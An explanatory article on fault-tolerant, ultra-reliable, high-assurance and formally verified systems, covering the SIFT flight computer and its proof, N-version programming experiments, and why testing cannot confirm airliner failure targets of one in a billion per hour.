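# Fault-Tolerant, Ultra-Reliable, High-Assurance and Formally Verified Systems, and Whether Machine Learning Can Earn the Labels

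## What the four labels claim

Engineers give the labels "fault-tolerant", "ultra-reliable", "high-assurance" and "formally verified" to computer systems whose failure could kill people or expose secrets. Such systems fly airliners, keep trains apart, shut down reactors and guard cryptographic keys. Before about 1980, designers rarely let software control dangerous machinery directly, according to a safety engineer's column in Communications of the ACM, but software now controls most of it. A system can deserve one of the four labels without deserving the others.

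### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues that grew out of a committee on terminology. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a broken part or a bug. An error is the resulting incorrect state inside the system. A failure is incorrect service that is visible from outside the system.

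Suppose an alarm clock rings only on weekdays, using a stored calendar to look up the day of the week. The programmer who wrote its date counter forgot about leap years. That omission is a fault, and for years it has no effect. On Tuesday 29 February 2028 the counter moves on to 1 March, and the clock now holds the wrong date, which is an error. The owner has no reason to notice, because the clock still rings on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The failure comes on Friday, when the stored calendar reads Saturday and the clock stays silent, so the owner oversleeps.

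Many errors never cause a failure. The program may overwrite the bad value before anything uses it, or a spare component may take over. A second alarm clock doesn't fix the first, but it still wakes the owner. Fault tolerance is the deliberate use of spares and cross-checks to keep service correct while faults are present.

### Random faults and design faults

The second clock helps if the quartz crystal in the first one cracks, since two crystals seldom crack on the same night. It doesn't help with the leap-year bug if both clocks are the same model. In *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA introduction, Butler (2008) stresses the need to distinguish physical faults from design errors, because engineers need very different techniques against each. Physical faults occur in components at random, such as when a memory bit sticks or interference flips it. A design fault is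 in every copy from the first day and causes an error when an input triggers it.

The European Space Agency lost a rocket because of this difference. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which gave the flight computer the launcher's orientation. Their hardware and software were identical, and one was a backup for the other. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) recounts that both failed at the same moment on the maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, and that the launcher broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The inquiry board traced the loss of guidance to specification and design errors in the units' software. The backup protected against a hardware failure in one unit, but not against errors that both units shared.

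An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write separate versions of the program and let the versions vote. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently, and they may not, because programmers who work apart can still make mistakes over the same difficult passage in the specification. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, worked through a case with three versions, each of which runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two of them go wrong together within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Independence is hard to establish by experiment, because joint failures would have to be as rare as the system failures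 that the designers want to rule out, and therefore as hard to measure.

### Failure rates

For random faults engineers usually assume a constant failure rate, written λ (lambda) and counted in failures per hour. The probability that a component is still working after t hours is then

R(t) = e^(−λt)

A computer with λ = 0.00001 per hour, or one failure per 100,000 hours on average, gets through a ten-hour flight with probability e^(−0.0001), or about 0.9999, so it fails on roughly one such flight in ten thousand. A constant failure rate implies that the component does not age, so an old unit that still works is as likely to survive the next hour as a new one. This is a fair approximation for electronics in the middle of their life, but a poor one for components close to wearing out.

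Software doesn't wear out, and in one sense a program is simply right or wrong. But nobody can predict its inputs in detail, and some of them trigger bugs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the 1993 journal version of Butler and Finelli's argument, shows that the same formula then applies. If each input has a small, fixed probability p of causing a failure and K inputs arrive per hour, λ is K times p.

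The same paper divides failure rates into three bands. Reliability is low if a system fails more than once in a thousand hours, and moderate between that rate and one failure in ten million hours. A system that fails less often than that is ultra-reliable. The computer in the example above is in the middle of the moderate band, but redundancy can make a system of such computers ultra-reliable, at least on short trips. Butler's primer describes a system of four such computers that vote, and counts it as lost once two have failed. The probability of loss over ten hours is about 6 in 100 million, or 6 in a billion per hour. Over a thousand hours without repair, the same system averages about 6 failures per ten million hours, which puts it back in the moderate band. These calculations leave out design faults.

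Testing can't fill that gap. Suppose a system must fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. Its average time to failure is then about ten billion hours, and Butler and Finelli calculate that a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see it fail once. Testing ten copies in parallel would cut the wait to about 114,000 years, and a single failure would still be weak statistical evidence. Anyone who calls a system ultra-reliable must therefore be relying on something besides its test record.

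### Reliability, safety, security and assurance

Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. A railway signal stuck at red, for example, is unreliable but fairly safe.

The opposite combination is more dangerous. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a shifting wind. An interlock held back two of its braking aids until the aircraft was firmly on the ground. Reverse thrust required weight on both main landing gears. The ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift, required either the same or wheels on both sides spinning faster than 72 knots. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and only then did the spoilers and reverse thrust come on. The wheel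 brakes took effect about four seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment and caught fire, and two people died. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives gives wrong decisions and actions by the flight crew as the probable cause, so it would be unfair to blame the interlock alone. But the interlock worked exactly as specified, and its correct operation used up runway that the crew needed.

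The column in Communications of the ACM argues from such cases that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings and never to software alone. Its example is the guidance software that was safe on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

Security means that nobody can read, alter or block what they have no authority over, even when an adversary tries to. A system can run for years without a fault and still leak all its secrets.

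Assurance, by contrast, concerns what people have grounds to believe about a system. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines it as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. A bridge that nobody has inspected may be sound, but it has no assurance.

### Specification, testing and proof

A specification states precisely what a system must do. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification describes the right behavior. The Warsaw interlock would have passed verification. Only validation could have caught the flaw in its rule, which equated "on the ground" with conditions that a real landing did not meet for nine seconds.

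Engineers verify software mainly by testing and, much less often, by proof. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results, but can't try everything. The Communications of the ACM column cites an estimate of 10^40 possible states for TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. In formal verification, engineers use the program's text, or a mathematical model of it, to prove that a property holds for all possible inputs. A computer usually checks the steps of the proof.

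A proof cannot repair a bad specification. The column reports that of the hundreds of software-related accidents its author has examined, none came from a faulty implementation of correct and complete requirements, so formal verification would have prevented none of them. But this evidence comes from industries that already spend heavily on catching coding mistakes, which may be why so few of those mistakes survive to cause an accident. In security, by contrast, Avizienis and colleagues point out that attackers typically exploit an ordinary coding flaw, such as a missing check on the length of an input, and a proof about the code can rule out flaws like that.

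Every proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct without being proved. This normally includes the processor and the proof checker, and often the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions. If any of these is wrong, the system may fail even if the proof is flawless. Butler's primer shows how to handle one such assumption explicitly. Engineers prove that the system is safe if enough hardware is working, then use failure rates to calculate the probability that enough is working. Both steps are needed because the proof covers design faults and the calculation covers random ones.

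### The four labels

An engineer who calls a system fault-tolerant claims that it keeps giving correct service despite faults of a stated number and kind. The stated number and kind make up the fault hypothesis, and the label means little without it. Aerospace specifications often state the hypothesis in shorthand. For example, a "fail-operational/fail-safe" system keeps working after one fault and shuts down harmlessly after another.

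An "ultra-reliable" system must fail less than once in ten million hours, whatever the cause. The label does not require any particular method of achieving this rate, which is close to impossible to measure directly.

Someone who calls a system high-assurance is claiming that its builders designed it for close examination and that independent reviewers have strong evidence that its critical properties hold. Those properties may concern safety or secrecy, and the label doesn't specify which.

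A formally verified system comes with a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a formal specification. This is the strongest of the four claims where the proof applies, but it guarantees nothing beyond that. A careful buyer therefore asks which property the proof covers, whether it concerns the model or the running code, and what is in the trusted base, the set of components the proof assumes are correct.

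### Descriptions and grades

No authority regulates the terms "fault-tolerant" and "formally verified". Any company can use them, so their worth depends on the details it publishes. "High-assurance" is also unregulated, but people often reserve it for products that have been through an outside evaluation.

A grade, by contrast, is a level on a scale that an organisation defines in a standard, and someone other than the developer decides whether a product has met it. Three scales matter most here.

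| Grade | Who writes the standard | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Design assurance level (DAL), E to A, for aircraft software and electronics | RTCA in the United States, jointly with EUROCAE in Europe | Aviation authorities, chiefly the American FAA and the European EASA |
| Safety integrity level (SIL), 1 to 4, for industrial and railway safety functions | The International Electrotechnical Commission; for European railways, the standards body CENELEC | Assessors independent of the project; on railways, usually a national safety authority as well |
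| Evaluation assurance level (EAL), 1 to 7, for the security of computer products | The governments behind the Common Criteria, which ISO and the IEC also publish as a standard | Licensed laboratories evaluate the product, and a national certification body issues the certificate |

A high grade mostly reflects how the developers worked and how closely somebody checked them, not how seldom the product fails. Avizienis and colleagues give three reasons why assessors fell back on grading development methods and how well developers applied them. For some properties, such as safety in the face of design faults, there is no accepted way to calculate a probability. Nobody can fully check whether the assumptions behind an analysis match reality. The specification itself probably contains faults. Grading methods is useful only if careful work leaves fewer faults behind, which is plausible, but no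 grade can show that this holds for a particular product.

### Why machine learning is a hard case

In a conventional project, people write requirements, programmers turn each requirement into code, and an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code. The grades depend heavily on this traceability.

In machine learning, engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. The network's behaviour comes from the data, and no particular number in it corresponds to the requirement "recognise a pedestrian". Nobody knows how to write that requirement exactly in terms of camera pixels, which is usually why the engineers turned to learning. An assessor therefore has no written rule to trace, and a mathematician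 has no full specification to prove the network against. Redundancy also helps less than it does with hardware. If the training examples left out people in wheelchairs and the network fails to detect them, that is a design fault, and every copy of the network has it.

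## SIFT, a fault-tolerant flight computer, and the proof made for it

In the 1970s NASA studied airliner designs that would save fuel by giving up much of their natural stability. If a computer failed on an ordinary airliner of the time, the crew took over its job or did without it. The new designs would need a computer to correct the aircraft's motion continuously. No crew could take over that job, so the computer had to be about as reliable as the rest of the aircraft.

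NASA began funding research on fault-tolerant flight computers in 1972, and one result was SIFT, short for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. SRI International, a research institute in California, designed the machine and wrote its software, and the Bendix Corporation built the hardware. SRI wanted SIFT to earn three of the four labels. It designed SIFT to be fault-tolerant, used probability theory to argue that it would be ultra-reliable, and set out to prove mathematically that the design and software were correct.

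The original documents give two versions of the reliability target. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) gives a failure rate of one in a billion per hour during a ten-hour flight. NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) and *Design Verification of SIFT* (Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz, 1987) give one in a billion for the whole ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. Both targets are far too low to confirm by testing, so SRI planned to calculate SIFT's failure rate from the measurable failure rate of a single computer.

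### How SIFT works

The machine Bendix built has up to eight identical computers, each with its own processor, memory, clock and connection to the aircraft's sensors and controls. The flight software consists of tasks, which are short programs that run repeatedly, many of them 10 to 20 times a second. Each run is called an iteration.

Every critical task runs on three or five of the computers. Before a computer uses the result of an earlier task, it collects every copy of that result and takes the majority value. Suppose three computers calculate an angle for a control surface and get 2.1, 2.1 and 57 degrees. The next task uses 2.1, and the software records an error against the third computer. The computers vote only on the data that pass between iterations, which keeps the traffic between them low.

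Voting is useless if a broken computer can damage the others, so the designers also had to isolate faults. In the 1978 design, a computer can read any other computer's memory but can write only to its own. In the finished machine, each computer broadcasts its results, and every receiver keeps a separate storage area for each sender, so garbage from a broken computer can't overwrite good data from the others. Time limits stop a working computer from waiting forever for a signal that never comes. Because of this isolation, SRI did not have to list the ways a processor might break. It treated each computer as either working or failed, and assumed that a failed one might do anything.

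The computers have to stay roughly synchronized, or they would vote on results from different iterations. Wensley and colleagues let the computers' clocks differ by up to 50 microseconds and did not force them to execute each instruction at the same instant. Because the timing is loose, a brief electrical disturbance hits the computers at different points in their work and is less likely to corrupt the same result in several of them.

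The last step is reconfiguration. Each computer reports the errors it has noticed to a task called the global executive. The global executive treats a computer as failed if two or more others report it, and moves that computer's work elsewhere. SIFT can then survive another fault, provided enough computers remain. The computers run several copies of the global executive and vote on the results, so one broken computer can't expel a good one.

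Some faults are hard to diagnose. If computer P sends bad data only to computer Q, the global executive can detect a conflict between them but cannot determine which is faulty. Voting still masks the bad data.

### The arithmetic of voting

SRI estimated that one main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, which gives a probability p of 0.001 that it fails during a ten-hour flight. Three voting units lose their majority if any two fail. Three pairs are possible, so the probability of this is about 3p², or 3 in a million. Five units lose their majority if any three fail. Ten such combinations are possible, so the probability is about 10p³, or 1 in 100 million. For seven units, it is about 35p⁴, or 3.5 in 100 billion.

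Five units therefore just meet the hourly target, since a failure probability of 1 in a billion per hour comes to 1 in 100 million over ten hours. They miss the whole-flight target by a factor of ten.

The finished units were less reliable than estimated. According to Moser and colleagues, each averaged somewhat less than 2,000 hours between failures, which puts p at 0.005 or more. Even at 0.005, seven voting units would lose their majority on about one flight in 45 million, missing both targets.

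Reconfiguration helps because a failed computer that SIFT has removed can no longer vote against the working ones. With five computers, p = 0.001 and each task running on three of them, SIFT can fail by running out of working computers. Wensley and colleagues define that as having fewer than two left, so four of the five must fail. The probability of that is about 5 in a trillion. SIFT can also fail if a second computer breaks before the software has dealt with the first. The probability that some computer fails during the flight is about 0.005. If reconfiguration takes one second, the probability that one of the other four fails in that time is about 1 in 9 million. Multiplying these gives about 6 in 10 billion, which meets even the stricter target. The speed of reconfiguration matters much more here than the number of spares.

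All these figures depend on the assumption that the computers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single event, such as a power surge, disables several units at once. If only one in a thousand unit failures has a cause that disables all the units at once, then with p = 0.001 such failures add one in a million to the probability of losing the system.

| Voting units | Failures that break the majority | Probability per flight if failures are independent | Probability per flight with the shared cause |
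|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 in a million | 4 in a million |
| 5 | 3 | 1 in 100 million | 1.01 in a million |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 1.00 in a million |

Going from three units to seven makes the system about 86,000 times safer without the shared cause, but only four times safer with it. With the shared cause, no number of extra units would bring the probability below one in a million.

Engineers can use separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding to help keep hardware failures independent. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume independence when all of these are in place, but the assumption can still be wrong. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant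 system.

### Why three clocks are not enough

SIFT's computers must keep correcting their clocks, because free-running clocks would drift more than 50 microseconds apart during a flight. The traditional method used three clocks. Each clock read the other two and set itself to the middle of the three values. If one clock was wrong, the middle value either came from a good clock or lay between the values of two good clocks.

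That reasoning fails if the faulty clock shows different times to different readers. Suppose clock A reads 100 microseconds and clock B reads 90, while faulty clock C shows 110 to A and 80 to B. The middle of A's three values (100, 90 and 110) is its own reading, and so is the middle of B's (100, 90 and 80). Neither clock makes a correction, and if C continues like this, A and B drift apart until the system fails.

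A badly degraded electrical pulse from clock C can have this effect without any intelligence in the clock, because two detectors that differ slightly will register the pulse at different times. Wensley and colleagues took this seemingly far-fetched coincidence seriously because they couldn't estimate its probability, and a design that may fail only once in a billion flights can't be left vulnerable to an event of unknown probability. They credit Earl Migneault of NASA with first warning them that the obvious solutions had problems.

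The same difficulty arises with clocks and whenever else several computers must agree on a value that comes from one source. In SIFT, a single computer may read a sensor and pass the reading to the rest. If it sends them different readings, working computers will calculate different results, and there may be no majority.

Pease and colleagues stated the problem in general form in 1980. Suppose unit A has to send a value to units B and C, which can then tell each other what they received. If A works, every other working unit must adopt the value that A sent. If A is faulty, the working units must still all adopt the same value, whatever it is. No method can guarantee this for three units when any one of them may be faulty. Consider three cases:

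- C is faulty. A sends 1 to both of the others, but C tells B that it received 0. B has to adopt 1, because A works.
- B is faulty. A sends 0 to both of the others, but B tells C that it received 1. C has to adopt 0, because A works.
- A is faulty. It sends 1 to B and 0 to C, and each correctly tells the other what it received.

B receives a 1 from A and a report of 0 from C whether A or C is faulty, so it can't tell the two cases apart and adopts 1. C likewise can't tell a faulty A from a faulty B, so it adopts 0. When A is faulty, the two working units therefore disagree. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty unit can keep sending false messages that are consistent with its earlier ones.

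This result extends to larger systems. Suppose some method let six units agree despite two faults. Three computers could then each do the work of two of the six units. If one computer broke, at most two units would be faulty, and the method would still work. The three computers could therefore agree despite one fault, which is impossible. The same grouping shows that agreement despite m faults takes at least 3m+1 units.

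Four units are enough to tolerate one fault. In SRI's method, each receiver compares the value it got directly from A with the values the other two receivers report, and adopts the majority. If A works, at most one of those three values is false, so the majority is right. If A is faulty, the other three units all work and report correctly, so they have the same three values and reach the same conclusion. If no two values match, they all mark A as faulty.

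To set the clocks, each computer uses this method to build a list of all the clock values. It drops any value that isn't close to at least two others and takes the middle of the rest. All the working computers have the same list, so they choose the same time.

In his note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, a paper he wrote with Pease and Shostak, Leslie Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. He adds that 2m+1 units can tolerate m faulty ones if they use digital signatures, since a faulty unit can then no longer misreport what another sent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease later named such faults in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. In a Byzantine fault, a unit may behave in any way, including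 by sending conflicting information to different units.

Three voting computers can mask one wrong result if they all start from the same inputs. The system needs a fourth computer to agree on those inputs despite one Byzantine fault.

### Separately written programs

Every computer in SIFT runs copies of the same software, so a bug can make them all fail together, and voting can't correct for it. SRI's approach was to prove that the software had no such bugs. Other engineers preferred N-version programming, in which N separately written versions of a program vote on the result. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg.

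Knight and Leveson ran an experiment in the mid-1980s to test whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification beforehand because an earlier experiment had run into ambiguities in it.

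The students tested their own programs, and each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. The experimenters used a different set for each program to avoid filtering out the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than chance would explain, with as many as eight failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

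In their later figures, a single program failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, and a voting group of three on 0.004%. Multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the programs fail independently, would have predicted a rate of about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.00015%, for the group. Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, a clear improvement over a single program of average quality, but far less than the factor of nearly 500 that this calculation predicts.

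The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students. Avizienis was a leading advocate of the method and first author on the taxonomy of faults, errors and failures. Knight and Leveson quote their critics' objections and answer them in turn in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the experiment's programming process "casual" and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the programs had low failure rates, better than any the critics had published for their own programs. The critics also complained that 200 test cases were far too few, but Knight and Leveson answered that these only screened out unsuitable programs after the students had done their own testing. They agreed that their procedures would not do for life-critical software. But they argued that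 anyone who claims a better process makes failures independent has to show it by experiment, and they found no sign that the critics had tested for independence.

The critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a group as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. The critics argued that a voter gives a wrong result only when the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no result has failed too, since otherwise a programmer could make any program perfectly reliable by having it always stop.

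Who is right depends on the application. When the two Gothenburg programs disagree, the signals turn red and the trains stop, so detecting a disagreement is enough. On the A310, the flap system disconnects after a disagreement and the crew use backup procedures. SIFT's aircraft couldn't fly without its computer, so getting no answer would be as bad as getting a wrong one.

The best evidence against the critics is a later experiment led by NASA, in which one of them, John Kelly, took part. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, using a method close to the critics' own. The researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, but the departure from independence looks smaller this time. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.02%, about twice what independence would predict. How much shared mistakes reduce reliability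 therefore varies widely between projects, and the 17-fold gain in the first experiment can't be used to predict the gain in another.

Cost was the other obstacle, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. They still need to measure how often the versions fail together.

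### What SRI proved

A proof that the software is correct would avoid the question of shared bugs. A full description of SIFT's correct behaviour would be too complicated for anyone to understand, so SRI's researchers wrote a series of descriptions of the same system. The top one treats SIFT almost as a single perfect computer, in which every task gets the right inputs and produces the right result. Lower ones introduce the separate processors and the voting, then the separate clocks and the messages, then the program on one processor. If each description logically implies the one above it, the lowest has every property that the top one requires.

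The main theorem is that SIFT produces correct results as long as enough computers are working for the votes to be correct. This is the first step of the two-step argument in Butler's primer.

In July 1983 NASA invited about 20 researchers, both supporters and sceptics of formal verification, to spend two days in Atlanta examining this work. SRI had already published technical papers on the proof. NASA's record of the meeting, with SRI's appendices, shows how much of the case for SIFT the proof covered.

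| Part of the case for SIFT | Position at the time of the review |
|---|---|
| Voting gives correct task results while enough computers work | SRI had a computer-checked proof for the design |
| The program text | SRI had proved parts of a tidied-up Pascal version, not the code that ran on SIFT |
| Clock synchronisation | SRI had a proof by hand, which no computer had checked |
| Correct and timely reconfiguration | SRI had not proved it |
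| The Pascal compiler and the processors | SRI assumed that they were correct |
| Whether every task finishes on time | Outside the proof effort |
| The probability that enough computers keep working | Outside the proof effort |

There was a gap between the proof and the running code because SRI had written the code it delivered to NASA before it had the detailed specification that the proof used. Some of the delivered software was also in machine-level code, which SRI made little progress on proving.

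The work uncovered four design faults, each of which would have kept SIFT from tolerating a fault in special circumstances. SRI's researchers told the reviewers that, even knowing the faults, they couldn't think of a test that would have been likely to expose them. Moser and colleagues describe two of the four. One was the reliance on three clocks. The other was that tasks not due to run did not refresh their default result at each iteration, so errors from brief disturbances could build up in the stored value. This is good evidence for the method, although it comes from the people who used it.

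### What the reviewers objected to

SRI had written its own axioms for some ordinary mathematical ideas used in the proof, and the reviewers found that three sets of these axioms were inconsistent or wrong. Anyone who starts from contradictory axioms can prove any statement, including a false one. One reviewer thought the errors would be disturbing in a finished product but had no direct bearing on research at this stage.

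Some reviewers also doubted that people could check the top-level description by reading it, although it was written for that purpose. A panel of experts had needed a day and a half to understand it. Others noticed that, since 1978, SIFT's computers had stopped choosing at run time which tasks to run where. They now followed fixed tables, which application programmers had to prepare for every possible combination of working and failed processors. The reviewers suspected that SRI had made at least some of these changes to keep the proof manageable, though one of them would still rather have "a reliable awkward system than an unreliable pretty one".

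The reviewers' harshest judgment concerned SRI's publications. One paper described a method used "to demonstrate rigorously that the SIFT computer meets its reliability requirements". Another reported a completed proof from the most abstract specification to the Pascal program. That paper did mention that the proof for reconfiguration was unfinished, but several reviewers had come to Atlanta believing that SRI had done much more than it had. The panel agreed that the claims were "strongly misleading", and NASA attributes many of the misunderstandings to omissions rather than false statements. The reviewers spent so much time establishing what SRI had done that they never properly discussed how useful such proofs could be.

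SRI replied that the project was meant to advance the science of verification, not to certify a computer. It conceded that the proof was incomplete, and said that even a complete one could not show that SIFT was reliable, because a proof covers only a mathematical description of the machine. It also defended checking proofs by computer. The checker had found so many small faults in the specifications that SRI's researchers would no longer trust a proof checked only by hand.

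After the meeting, José Meseguer of SRI worked out the mathematical basis of the method, and this exposed another gap. Nobody had proved that SIFT could carry out every schedule the top-level description allowed. That description put no limits on the schedule, so it implied that SIFT could run all its tasks at the same time. SRI's researchers acknowledged the gap in their appendix to NASA's report, but maintained that the proofs they had completed were correct and made up most of the full argument.

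NASA paid for a further round of work with new tools. By 1987 Moser and colleagues had checked proofs for the design again and added proofs that it met some of the assumptions behind the probability calculation. They still had to assume that the compiler and processors were correct and that hardware failures were independent, and they relied on people to judge the failure rates and the top-level specifications. Checking a change to a proof often took closer to an hour than a minute on their computer, and they concluded that proofs of this size were not yet practical as a routine method. Later projects, such as the seL4 kernel, produced proofs that extended to the code of a working system.

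## The one-in-a-billion rule for airliners and the 2025 Airbus A320 recall

SRI designed SIFT for a failure rate of about one in a billion per hour. Airliner manufacturers work to the same figure today for every failure that could destroy the aircraft. The figure comes from guidance on a safety rule known as 25.1309, which the FAA enforces in the United States and EASA in Europe. The rule uses terms such as "extremely improbable", and the agencies' guidance assigns numbers to them.

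### Hazard classes

A manufacturer starts by listing failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, whatever faults cause it. An example is uncommanded movement of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. Engineers judge how severe each condition would be and put it in one of five classes, with more severe conditions required to be rarer.

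| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | A passenger's screen goes blank | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, for reference only | D |
| Major | Noticeably smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
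| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The software level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop a program that could cause the condition.

A catastrophic condition has to be "extremely improbable". According to the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), EASA defines this as a condition that is not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

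EASA derives the billion in three steps. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, and a new design should do no worse, which gives a target of one in ten million hours for all systems together. But an engineer working on the brakes can't tell whether the whole aircraft will meet that target until colleagues have analysed every other system. EASA therefore assumes that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gives each an equal share:

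10^−6 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10^−9 per flight hour

EASA acknowledges that the hundred is an arbitrary assumption. The accident rate in the first step is historical, and airliners have become much safer since, but the figure has stayed the same. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA also plans to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a failure condition with a rate of exactly one in a billion per hour has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once, which implies about 100 million flight hours in all. They consider this a reasonable requirement because an aircraft has many critical systems. If all hundred conditions were exactly at their limits, about ten accidents would be expected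 in the same fleet, so most of the conditions need to be well below the limit.

### Single and hidden failures

A low probability of failure is not enough by itself. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told engineers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the aircraft could still fly on and land safely. Sassofia (2024) finds the same principle in EASA's standards. So if losing a valve would be catastrophic, the aircraft needs some other protection, even if such valves fail only once in ten billion hours.

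A backup gives no protection if it has already failed unnoticed, which engineers call a latent failure. In August 2024 the FAA issued a new version of the rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardised how manufacturers assess systems such as flight controls. AIN's *FAA Updates Certification Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) describes latent failures in critical systems as the rule's main target. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that another layer of protection is impractical, that the hidden failure is present no more than a thousandth of the time, and that once it is present, the other failure happens at most about once in 100,000 hours.

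At the same time, the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance with *AC 25.1309-1B*. The old guidance had a single "improbable" band from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The new guidance separates hazardous conditions from major ones, as EASA already did.

### Why testing cannot confirm the figure

Suppose a system runs for T hours without failing. If its true failure rate is λ, the probability of such a clean run is e^(−λT). A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where

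e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

A thousand hours without failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 per hour. To lower that bound to one in a billion, the tester needs three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years running a single copy of the system. If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7 billion hours in total.

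This calculation treats the program as fixed, but developers repair the bugs they find. Reliability-growth models are meant to make use of those repairs. They fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each repair, then use the curve to estimate the rate after the latest one. Butler and Finelli tested this method on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate about fourfold.

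Each cut in the failure rate also makes the next bug take about four times as long to appear. Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second and may fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion, so its failure probability per input must be below about 3 in a million billion. The curve reaches that level after 23 repairs, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve still holds at failure rates far lower than anyone has observed.

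Accelerated testing helps when a program rarely takes new inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control program can't benefit from this, because it needs new inputs many times a second. Even for a program with one input a minute and tests that run a thousand times faster than real time, they found that finding the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years.

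Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the system's estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. If such an error could bring down an aircraft, the error rate from that one fault would be more than twenty times the limit.

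A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much less reliable that could make the program. Most growth models assume that every repair works, or average out the ones that don't. The only statistical way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time, which brings back the original problem.

### How far other evidence can help

Engineers assessing a new flight computer already know who built it, how they built it, and how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines such prior belief with test results, to calculate how much this knowledge can add.

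They describe the engineer's belief about the failure rate by a standard family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

An engineer with no prior knowledge has, in effect, a = 1 and b = 0, so the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, that chance is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of failing within the next thousand, and an engineer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first observe a billion.

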